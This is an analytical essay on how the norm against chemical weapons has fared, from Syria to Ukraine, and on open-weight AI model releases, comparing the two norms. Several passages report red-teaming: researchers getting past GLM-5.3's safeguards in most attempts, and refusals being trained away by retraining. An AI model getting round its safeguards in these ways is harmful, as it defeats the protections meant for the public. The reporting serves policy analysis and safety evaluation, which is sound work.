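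Price overstated part of his case when he wrote that no country had been contemplating intervention before the chemical attacks, since several governments were already arming one side or the other. His claim is stronger for Western air strikes, which became conceivable in 2013 because of the gas attacks. Those strikes would have punished the use of a particular weapon, and few people expected them to end the war. Bentley is right that the agreement did little for most Syrians, but that does not prove they would have been better off without it.

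### The move to chlorine

Syria kept using gas after it joined the treaty. Schneider and Lütkefend reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336 of them. They attribute about 98% of these to the government and the rest to Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria. About 90% came after the Ghouta attack, and at least 89% involved chlorine. As of May 2020, GPPi had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

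Some of the jump after 2013 may reflect better records, because local medical staff had little training in recognising gas before Ghouta. Schneider and Lütkefend also warn that early reporting was patchy. They accepted a report if one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it. Many of their partners worked in opposition areas, so the study may have missed attacks in government-held areas. Even after a large correction, the figures would still show a campaign of hundreds of attacks by a member of the treaty.

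Chlorine suited a government that wanted to keep using gas without provoking another crisis, because Syria could still buy it for water treatment and it is much less lethal than sarin. Schneider and Lütkefend count 188 deaths directly from chlorine, about two for every three chlorine attacks, and more than 5,000 injuries. By the American figure, the attack on Ghouta killed more than seven times as many people in one night. Schneider and Lütkefend infer that low death tolls made the chlorine attacks less likely to reach the international news.

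The switch away from sarin suggests that Assad's forces were looking for the amount of gas that other countries would tolerate. They went on using gas, so dislike of it does not explain the switch, and they would have had less reason to switch if they had feared no punishment. A shortage of sarin may also have played a part, although Syria had kept some. International investigators have confirmed no sarin attack between late August 2013 and March 2017, when sarin was used again.

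### Who investigators hold responsible

The Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW in 2015 to identify who had used gas in Syria. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017, and the team closed. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation itself assign responsibility for attacks.

The two teams have together attributed ten attacks to Syrian government forces and three to Islamic State. The ten include the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people, and the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

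The investigators' total of ten is far below GPPi's count of more than 300 because they examined few cases, often without access to the site, and required stronger proof. They did not reject the other cases. Neither team has ruled on Ghouta, the deadliest attack of the war.

### Did gas help Assad?

*The Future of Chemical Weapons* (2018), by Geoffrey Chapman, Hassan Elbahtimy and Susan Martin, examines the use of gas in Syria at Ghouta and in the 2014 chlorine attacks on the Hama plains. According to Kosal's review (2019, *Article Review 114*), they assessed its tactical value, its use to victimise civilians, and the international response. They found that gas had limited military value and provoked a substantial international reaction, so other states were unlikely to want it. They argued that Syria's conduct would threaten the norm against chemical weapons only if governments concluded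 from it that gas brings greater gains or smaller losses than they had thought.

In Schneider and Lütkefend's account, the Syrian government preferred to use chemical weapons on towns rather than on rebel positions at the front, even when it was losing ground there. They say the aim was to combine chemical attacks with sieges and conventional bombing to punish whole communities living under the opposition until they fled or surrendered. Five opposition strongholds suffered a quarter of all the chemical attacks. By 2019 more than two-thirds of Syrians had left their homes, and one opposition town after another had surrendered. Gizmodo reported that Schneider told the Washington Post "the strategy worked".

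Neither side claims that chlorine won battles. They disagree about what gas added to a campaign that was already brutal. Schneider and Lütkefend stress that the same military units delivered chlorine and ordinary explosives to the same towns, which makes the separate effect of gas very hard to measure. Their evidence that the whole campaign emptied towns is strong. But explaining the choice of weapon requires knowing how much the attacker gained by using gas as well as bombs, and that remains uncertain.

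Syrian commanders used gas repeatedly over five years, which suggests they thought it was effective. This is weaker evidence that it was than it may appear, because American commanders in Vietnam also kept requesting herbicides whose benefits nobody had established.

Cross offers another reason for the attacks. He quotes an American intelligence assessment that the government struck Khan Shaykhun because a rebel offensive threatened important infrastructure in Hama province. He also quotes an official's view that the government was short of soldiers. He cites Chris Quillen, who argues that Arab governments turned to gas as a last resort after conventional forces had failed, which would show that the norm still had some strength. The assessment may be right about Khan Shaykhun, but several hundred chlorine attacks over five years do not look like a last resort.

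Chapman, Elbahtimy and Martin seem too optimistic about the penalties attackers face. The Ghouta attack led to a real threat of war, but the response to the chlorine attacks of 2014 was a fact-finding mission, and the attacks continued.

### Air strikes and lost votes

Governments tried threats, missiles and diplomatic penalties against Assad, with different results.

| Action against Syria | What followed |
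|---|---|
| American threat of air strikes, September 2013 | Syria joined the CWC and gave up its declared stocks; chlorine attacks began within months |
| American missile strike on an air base after Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Investigators have confirmed no later sarin attack; chlorine attacks continued, including at Douma |
| American, British and French strikes after Douma, April 2018 | GPPi's 2019 study recorded no further attack; the United States alleged one in Idlib province in May 2019 |
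| Loss of voting rights at the OPCW, April 2021 | The Assad government met none of the OPCW's demands before it fell in December 2024 |

The 2017 strikes on Syria may have partly deterred the use of sarin, and the 2018 strikes may have done the same for chlorine. But by April 2018 Assad was winning the war, and the rebels around Damascus surrendered that month, so he had less to gain from gas. The Heritage Foundation's *Syria's Use of Chemical Weapons Demands Further U.S. Action* cites the reported attack in Idlib as a sign that Syria kept the weapons and the will to use them. That report concerns one incident, and the decline in attacks after April 2018 is much clearer.

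Cross thinks that a credible military threat is probably the only effective restraint. He suggests that the 2017 strike on Syria failed because the United States acted alone, which made the norm against chemical weapons look weak. Three countries took part in the 2018 strike, and fewer chemical attacks followed, but two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the course of the war had changed between them.

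The OPCW's penalty was milder and slower. In July 2020 its governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind three attacks in March 2017 and the chemical weapons it still held, and to settle the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states took away Syria's right to vote, stand for election to the council or hold office, according to the Oman Observer. Newsday notes that no member had received such a penalty before.

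The Syrian government had already survived years of sanctions and could manage without its vote at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It is also unclear how much of its isolation resulted from its use of gas, since it was bombing hospitals and torturing prisoners as well. Arab governments readmitted Syria to the Arab League in 2023, although it still had not met the OPCW's demands. A rebel offensive overthrew Assad the next year, and the penalties for using gas contributed little to his fall.

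### What inspectors found in 2026

Syria's new authorities let the OPCW visit sites that Assad had hidden. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes a visit in May to several undeclared sites, where inspectors found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Earlier tests on barrels buried elsewhere had found two chemical warfare agents. Some material may be lost, because 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army opened an investigation into the disappearance.

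The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. This adds to the evidence that government forces carried out that attack, though it is not a formal finding. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Council the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. The old stored munitions prove that Syria had concealed weapons, but the later sarin and chlorine attacks are better proof that it was still using them.

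In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Nakamitsu reported in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014. The bombs were empty but still count as chemical weapons under the treaty. Syria's ambassador said his government was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

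The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights on 9 July by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, according to DW. A 2021 rule required Syria to meet all the 2020 demands first, and in late May the OPCW still recorded that it had met none. But in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to take progress into account, adding that their decision set no precedent.

The exception was sensible because the new government had not carried out the attacks and needed help to clear up after them. But Syria disclosed its weapons because its rulers changed, not because its voting rights were suspended, so the case gives little reason to hope that suspension will reform a government that stays in power.

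### Ukraine, Sudan and Yemen

In the newer wars, what the OPCW has established is much narrower than what governments allege.

| War | Established by the OPCW | Alleged by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | CS tear gas in samples from the front; no finding on who used it | The United States, the Netherlands and Germany accuse Russia of using CS and chloropicrin, a choking agent of the First World War; Russia denies it and accuses Ukraine |
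| Sudan | Nothing | The United States accuses the army of using chemical weapons in 2024; the army-led government denies it |
| Yemen | Nothing | Yemen's government accuses the Houthi movement of using toxic substances in Taiz |

The war in Ukraine is the most interesting of the three as a test of the theories. Large parts of the front have been nearly static for years, with soldiers in trenches. Russia inherited the world's largest declared chemical arsenal and finished destroying it in 2017, and Western governments say its operatives have since used nerve agents against individuals. Under utility theory, these conditions should create pressure to use more than tear gas. Yet nobody has confirmed a battlefield attack with mustard or a nerve agent.

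Several things could explain this. Ukrainian troops have masks, and Western governments warned Russia in 2022 that they would respond to a chemical attack. Explosive drones have also made it much easier to hit soldiers in trenches, so gas offers less advantage. Stigma may contribute too, but CS is already illegal as a method of warfare, so concern for the law cannot explain much.

Schelling thought that enemies could keep to a limit of "no gas" but not to one of "some gas". If the allegations about CS are right, Russia has broken the "no gas" limit, while a second limit, between irritants and deadlier agents, has mostly held. That counts against Schelling's prediction, at least so far. If the chloropicrin allegation is confirmed, it would suggest that the second limit is also weakening.

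Stricker (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, proposed giving Russia 90 days to demonstrate compliance or lose its voting rights, as Syria did. But investigators had formally named Syrian forces as responsible before the members suspended Syria, and they have no authority to do the same in Ukraine. The special monitoring mechanism she calls for there would help only if the members gave it that power. Members did impose a smaller penalty in 2023, when they declined to re-elect Russia to the governing council.

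The United States announced in May 2025 that it had concluded Sudan used chemical weapons. It imposed sanctions but did not publish its evidence. Amnesty International had alleged in 2016 that government forces used chemical weapons in Darfur, in western Sudan. Horschig and Tezcür concede that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence, but they object that no investigation followed and that Sudan later joined the OPCW's governing council.

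Horschig and Tezcür contrast this with the response to the 2018 attack in Salisbury, when a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. OPCW experts soon went to Britain, and Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. They think the difference reflects whose lives the norm protects. It is also partly because Britain invited inspectors to its own territory, whereas the Sudanese government did not want them in Darfur. But any other OPCW member could have demanded a challenge inspection, and none did, so the indifference they describe was real.

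The symptoms reported from Yemen can have other causes. Experience in Syria supports taking such reports seriously but waiting before accepting them. Schneider and Lütkefend point out that many symptoms of chlorine exposure are not specific to chemical weapons, and they set aside 162 of the 498 Syrian reports they reviewed.

### Does a violation weaken the norm?

Price argued in 2013 that the Ghouta attack had strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons. He saw no "stampede of would-be violators" waiting to follow Syria, even if it escaped an American attack. By contrast, he thought other governments might well copy the Bush administration's use of torture.

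That prediction has held up fairly well for lethal gas. In the thirteen years since, investigators have attributed attacks in war to one government and one armed group, both in Syria. If the American account is right, Sudan's government has also carried out such attacks. Price was too hopeful about Syria, however. He credited the reinforced taboo with preventing further chemical attacks there, but most of the attacks that GPPi counted came later.

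Cross takes the opposite view, that each use without an effective response weakens the norm and may embolden other embattled governments. He finds no evidence that Rhodesia's white-minority government even discussed foreign reactions before it poisoned guerrillas in the 1970s. Rhodesia was already under international sanctions, and stigma can hardly deter a government that is already an outcast. Cross's case that the norm has weakened over time is less convincing, because Rhodesia acted before the CWC existed and governments reacted more strongly to Ghouta than they had to Halabja.

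CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* also concludes that Assad's attacks undermined the norm. CSIS expects future users to begin with riot control agents and move gradually to toxic industrial or pharmaceutical chemicals, while spreading disinformation and obstructing the collection of evidence. The use of riot control agents in Ukraine fits the first step, and the Sudanese allegation, if true, would fit the second, though in different countries. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* adds that treating states as the norm's guardians can hide the fact that states, including liberal democracies, may find such weapons appealing. An older example is the United States' use of tear gas in Vietnam.

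The evidence therefore suggests that the norm has weakened at the edges more than it has collapsed. Governments have tested it with agents that kill fewer people, have ordinary uses or are carried by police, and the penalties have been small. Hundreds of chlorine attacks led mostly to reports, whereas sarin attacks led to threats and missile strikes.

### What the denials show

Almost every government accused of a chemical attack has denied it. Iraq did so until 1988, and Syria, Russia and Sudan have done so since. Price took the denials from both sides in Syria as a sign that a government that wants to be accepted as a legitimate state could not admit to using gas. Nobody has revived Germany's 1915 claim that gas is a proper weapon.

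Denial is easy, though, and it can protect the attacker. Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation in Syria, and according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World* it has also tried to discredit the OPCW. Working to keep an ally's guilt uncertain would have been pointless if a finding of guilt did no harm. These efforts also made punishment less likely, so the stigma led to better concealment as well as some restraint.

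The pattern also distinguishes the two parts of stigma, fear of punishment and aversion to gas. Assad's forces used gas most often when the agent was common and the death tolls were low, as one would expect of leaders who fear punishment but feel little aversion. Denials are not evidence for or against aversion, because a government would deny an attack whether it was ashamed or only feared punishment.

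Soldiers have sometimes been less careful than their governments to hide chemical use. In December 2023 a Russian marine brigade described its use of irritant grenades in Ukraine on its own social media channel. The brigade apparently did not think of tear gas as a chemical weapon, or did not expect to face consequences for using it. If soldiers and officials began to speak of chlorine in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence that the norm against chemical weapons is weakening than another denied attack.

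### The halt in American funding

A norm also weakens when governments stop paying to enforce it. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned in October 2026 that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as Syria was making progress. In June 2025 the United States had also lifted sanctions on Assad's chemical weapons scientists as part of restoring relations with Damascus, a decision examined earlier in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026).

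The OPCW's general budget is also short. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* on 23 November that the organisation lacked about €21 million, a quarter of its budget for the year, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of munitions in Syria may stop for a time. In September an American diplomat had told the Security Council that a separate fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions for 2026 and 2027, but those missions also depend on the OPCW's ordinary staff and laboratories.

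The United States still condemns the use of gas, but its arrears lower the chance that inspectors will catch the next violator. That chance matters a good deal if, as in Syria, the leaders who hold the weapons fear exposure more than they dislike gas.

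## Who releases model weights today and who holds them back

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a rule to enforce, even when governments fund them badly. No treaty covers the publication of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Each developer decides for itself whether to publish, within a few national rules, and outsiders have to infer its motives from what it says and what it gives up by its decision.

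### How far the open models trail

In late 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights on their own servers. The best models with published weights are Chinese. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by early December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was weaker overall than the best American models of July, according to Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*.

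Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the score an open one reaches now. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks, so it was four to seven months behind. The research group Epoch AI lists similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 tests, eight of them private.

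| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag measured on private tests is probably more accurate. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than all these measurements and may have narrowed the gap in coding. Even with the longer lag, a skill that a closed developer considers dangerous has lately become available to everyone within a year.

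### Five decisions and their motives

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019. Competition seems to have prompted the decision. That January, days after an open model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

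*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes those tests. A developer who tests only the model it publishes learns little about misuse, since others can retrain it. The team therefore acted as an attacker and retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on security contests. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It may have slightly surpassed other open models in biology. The team said these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

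This is a sensible way to test an open model, and publishing the method let others criticise it. But the testers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and their worst case covered only the retraining methods they had in 2025, although the weights will still be in circulation when better methods exist.

To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training and measured the effect on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. The published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and Moonshot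 kept the general coding skills that customers want.

Removing dangerous texts from training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because attackers can train refusals away fairly easily. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, found that models trained without certain dangerous biology texts resisted long attempts to retrain them, though they could still use such information when a user supplied it.

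Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story. The company gave up some performance, which is better evidence of concern about misuse than the statement is. It also had political reasons to look careful, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned American chips. China proposed export controls on some hacking tools the week before the launch, but Moonshot must have filtered its training data before then, so it could at most have anticipated the controls.

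Z.ai's handling of its next model, GLM-5.3, is harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection. It published the weights two weeks later (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews 2026, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*).

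The two weeks achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and found that Anthropic's own safeguards held against the same techniques. Even excellent safeguards would have been temporary once the weights were public.

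Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. When a closed developer refuses to publish weights, that is weak evidence of caution, because the developer makes its money by selling access to them. Limiting the sale of Mythos Preview is better evidence, since it meant turning customers away.

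Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship model looks mainly commercial. In August it said it would publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it kept those of the successor, Qwen4-Max, private and promised to publish only smaller models in the series. It did not cite danger as the reason, although it had considered misuse and caution would have reflected well on it. It had removed data on attack skills from the model's training and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

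Developers have a commercial reason to hold weights back. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that it has paid Alibaba nothing. Chinese developers have begun to ask for a share. According to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* ("Is open-source AI's free lunch over?", 2026), Kimi K3's licence requires companies that take in more than $20 million a year from selling the model as a service to negotiate terms, with Moonshot's share as high as 30%. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a similar plan for Qwen3.8-Max. Keeping the next flagship private goes further, because every customer then has to pay.

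### What openness is good for

Companies like Airbnb benefit from open weights because they can adapt a model, keep customers' data on machines they choose and avoid paying for each request. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes very large savings once an open model can do a task, though closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings directly, and a supplier cannot cut off a government or hospital that already has the weights.

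Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the site where most developers share weights, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

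Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a careful argument for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should count only marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other software. Critics should first identify the threat, how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and only then assess what the model adds and how easily defenders can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to the studies of the time and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk in most cases.

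The argument is right about any single release. A model that repeats what is in every textbook does not make anyone more dangerous, and warnings about a model should take into account what is already available. The argument is weaker for a series of releases, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers consider a model harmless if it scores no more than five points above the best open model on a hacking test. After ten releases, the best open model could score 50 points higher without any developer breaking the rule. Moonshot's standard is stricter, since it rules out any advance on the frontier, but the frontier still moves whenever another developer is less careful. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on its test, so publishing a model at 81% did not raise the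 maximum.

### Evidence of misuse

The best-documented harm from open models so far is the creation of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making these images with freely available image generators on their own computers, where no company could refuse the request. This clearly meets the marginal-risk test, because people could not have made so many of these images without the software.

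There is less evidence about language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open Qwen model to write its commands, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could in principle have blocked its access. The attack was simple, and a competent programmer could have written it by hand.

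Attackers have also used closed models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. It noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Z.ai could do none of that for a copy of GLM-5.3 running on someone else's machine, and such misuse is also much less likely to become public. The small number of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

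Tests suggest that the potential has grown. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and their British colleagues found that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

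### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid publishing model weights, but it places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open ones. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, may also ask a developer to withdraw a model, but this has little effect once the weights are published because withdrawal does not delete existing copies.

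American federal law does not forbid developers from releasing model weights. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, and the White House's new voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only closed models. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they release their models' weights.

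In Washington, the louder complaint is about open models from China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, issued a joint report through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. DoorDash told them it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and that replacing one could take six months. The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban would be impossible, in remarks reposted on Slashdot.

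The chairs point to security risks, but the main remedy they propose is an American alternative that companies can download. If Congress follows their advice, the United States will publish more capable weights than it does now.

China's government has backed open models as industrial policy. The chairs call this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a related argument about Chinese industry in *Two Loops* (2026). But in October 2026, China proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft could cover open models if regulators decide that posting weights publicly is an export. That would give Beijing a reason to stop a release like GLM-5.3, though doing so would somewhat undermine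 its own strategy.

### Conceal, excuse or defend

Governments accused of gas attacks have nearly always denied them, whereas AI developers announce their releases as achievements. The accusations developers resist are about how they made a model. For example, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

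Developers that release model weights now feel some need to explain themselves, whereas a few years ago they could say almost nothing about misuse and expect few questions. Moonshot argued that openness helps more organisations secure their own software, and it described the limits it had set. Z.ai cited danger to excuse a delay to its customers, and the model card published with its weights described the model's hacking skills under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability". OpenAI published the tests that it thought justified its release.

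This is the beginning of a procedural norm that developers should test for dangerous skills and say why publishing is acceptable. There is not yet a norm against releasing dangerous models. Z.ai published a model that it had described as too capable to release without further work. Testers then showed how easily the model's safeguards failed, and no government or customer is known to have penalised the company. Alibaba kept its best model private without citing danger. None of these developers has announced an open release and then permanently abandoned it because the model was too dangerous.

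## What chemical restraint implies for a norm against releasing dangerous models

Governments that refrain from gas attacks still buy and sell chlorine, and nobody reproaches them for it. The norm against gas applies to using it as a weapon. A norm against publishing dangerous model weights would instead apply to a supplier, often one whose product benefits most of its users, and the harm would come later, from someone the developer has never met.

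Following the chemical precedent literally would mean leaving model weights freely available and punishing whoever uses them to attack people, which criminal law already does. The nearest AI equivalent of the norm against gas is an agreement about how AI is used. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

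Supply still matters because the norm against gas acts on governments, which are easy to identify and at least somewhat sensitive to disgrace. It did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, and against groups like that states rely on precursor controls and the police. Many who might misuse a published model are also criminals or terrorists, and Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI to such groups.

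### Precursor controls as a closer parallel

A company that sells thiodiglycol is in some ways like a developer that publishes weights. Its product is lawful, but it is hard to decide what the company owes to people whom a few of its customers might harm. The Australia Group's members respond by screening buyers, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) cites the group as evidence that states can keep to an informal agreement.

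Export control works by checking who is buying a chemical, how much and for what. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who its users are, and the quantity supplied doesn't matter because anyone with the weights can copy them. Phillips Petroleum could refuse a second order when it grew suspicious, but a developer that has published a dangerous model can't cut off later users.

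An article in Just Security makes the related objection that export controls on open models would destroy open access, by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks such controls can work only before a model is published. In his opening example, from June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A government can evidently treat access to a hosted model as an export, but it cannot have a published model switched off in the same way.

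The best equivalent of a precursor is probably the computer chip. Chips are physical, a few firms make the best ones, and a developer needs many of them to train a strong model. However, Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Chinese rules on AI services govern companies in China but cannot recall copies of a model held abroad.

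Precursor controls are a good guide to who should bear the duty. They are a poor guide to how to carry it out, because a developer has to judge everyone who might use a model before publishing it, whereas a chemical exporter can judge each buyer.

### What others have drawn from chemical arms control

In their work on military AI, Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions. In their account, a limit lasts if states want it and can carry it out. States want it when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can carry it out when the line is clear, when they can comply and check that others do, and when few countries have to agree. A pledge of "no AI" would lack the clarity of "no gas" because AI is a general technology, and they compare such a pledge to renouncing industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. They think states might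 agree to limit particular military uses, but they doubt that anyone can stop such a diffuse technology from spreading.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied the OPCW and four other security arrangements for lessons about AI. They put inspection first, noting that the Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They add that the OPCW attracts members by supporting peaceful chemistry, and that it depends on others for enforcement, as Syria showed. But they overrate the power to make challenge inspections, which they call crucial to the OPCW's effectiveness, although no member has ever requested one.

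Two papers on controlling AI through its hardware, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also look to the OPCW as a model, though the later one stresses the analogy's limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) rejects the comparison with controlled materials, arguing that weights are more like encryption software than uranium centrifuges, so restricting them mostly moves the risk elsewhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers turn to norms, transparency and networks of experts where checking compliance looks impossible.

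Few of these works deal with publication itself. The personal essay *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (2026) does, and it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group as proof that societies already restrict dangerous capabilities. The Australia Group supports this argument, but the Convention supports it less well because it leaves nearly all trade in chlorine unrestricted.

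Most proposals about release ask for tests. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, and that the rule would have to cover China. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from rules on risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on safety. An open letter from the technology industry, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but says prohibition is the wrong response.

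None of this amounts to a taboo, and none of these sources covers which causes of restraint from gas would also restrain a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The comparison below is inferred from the chemical record. Its scores are judgements, and the figures in its example are invented.

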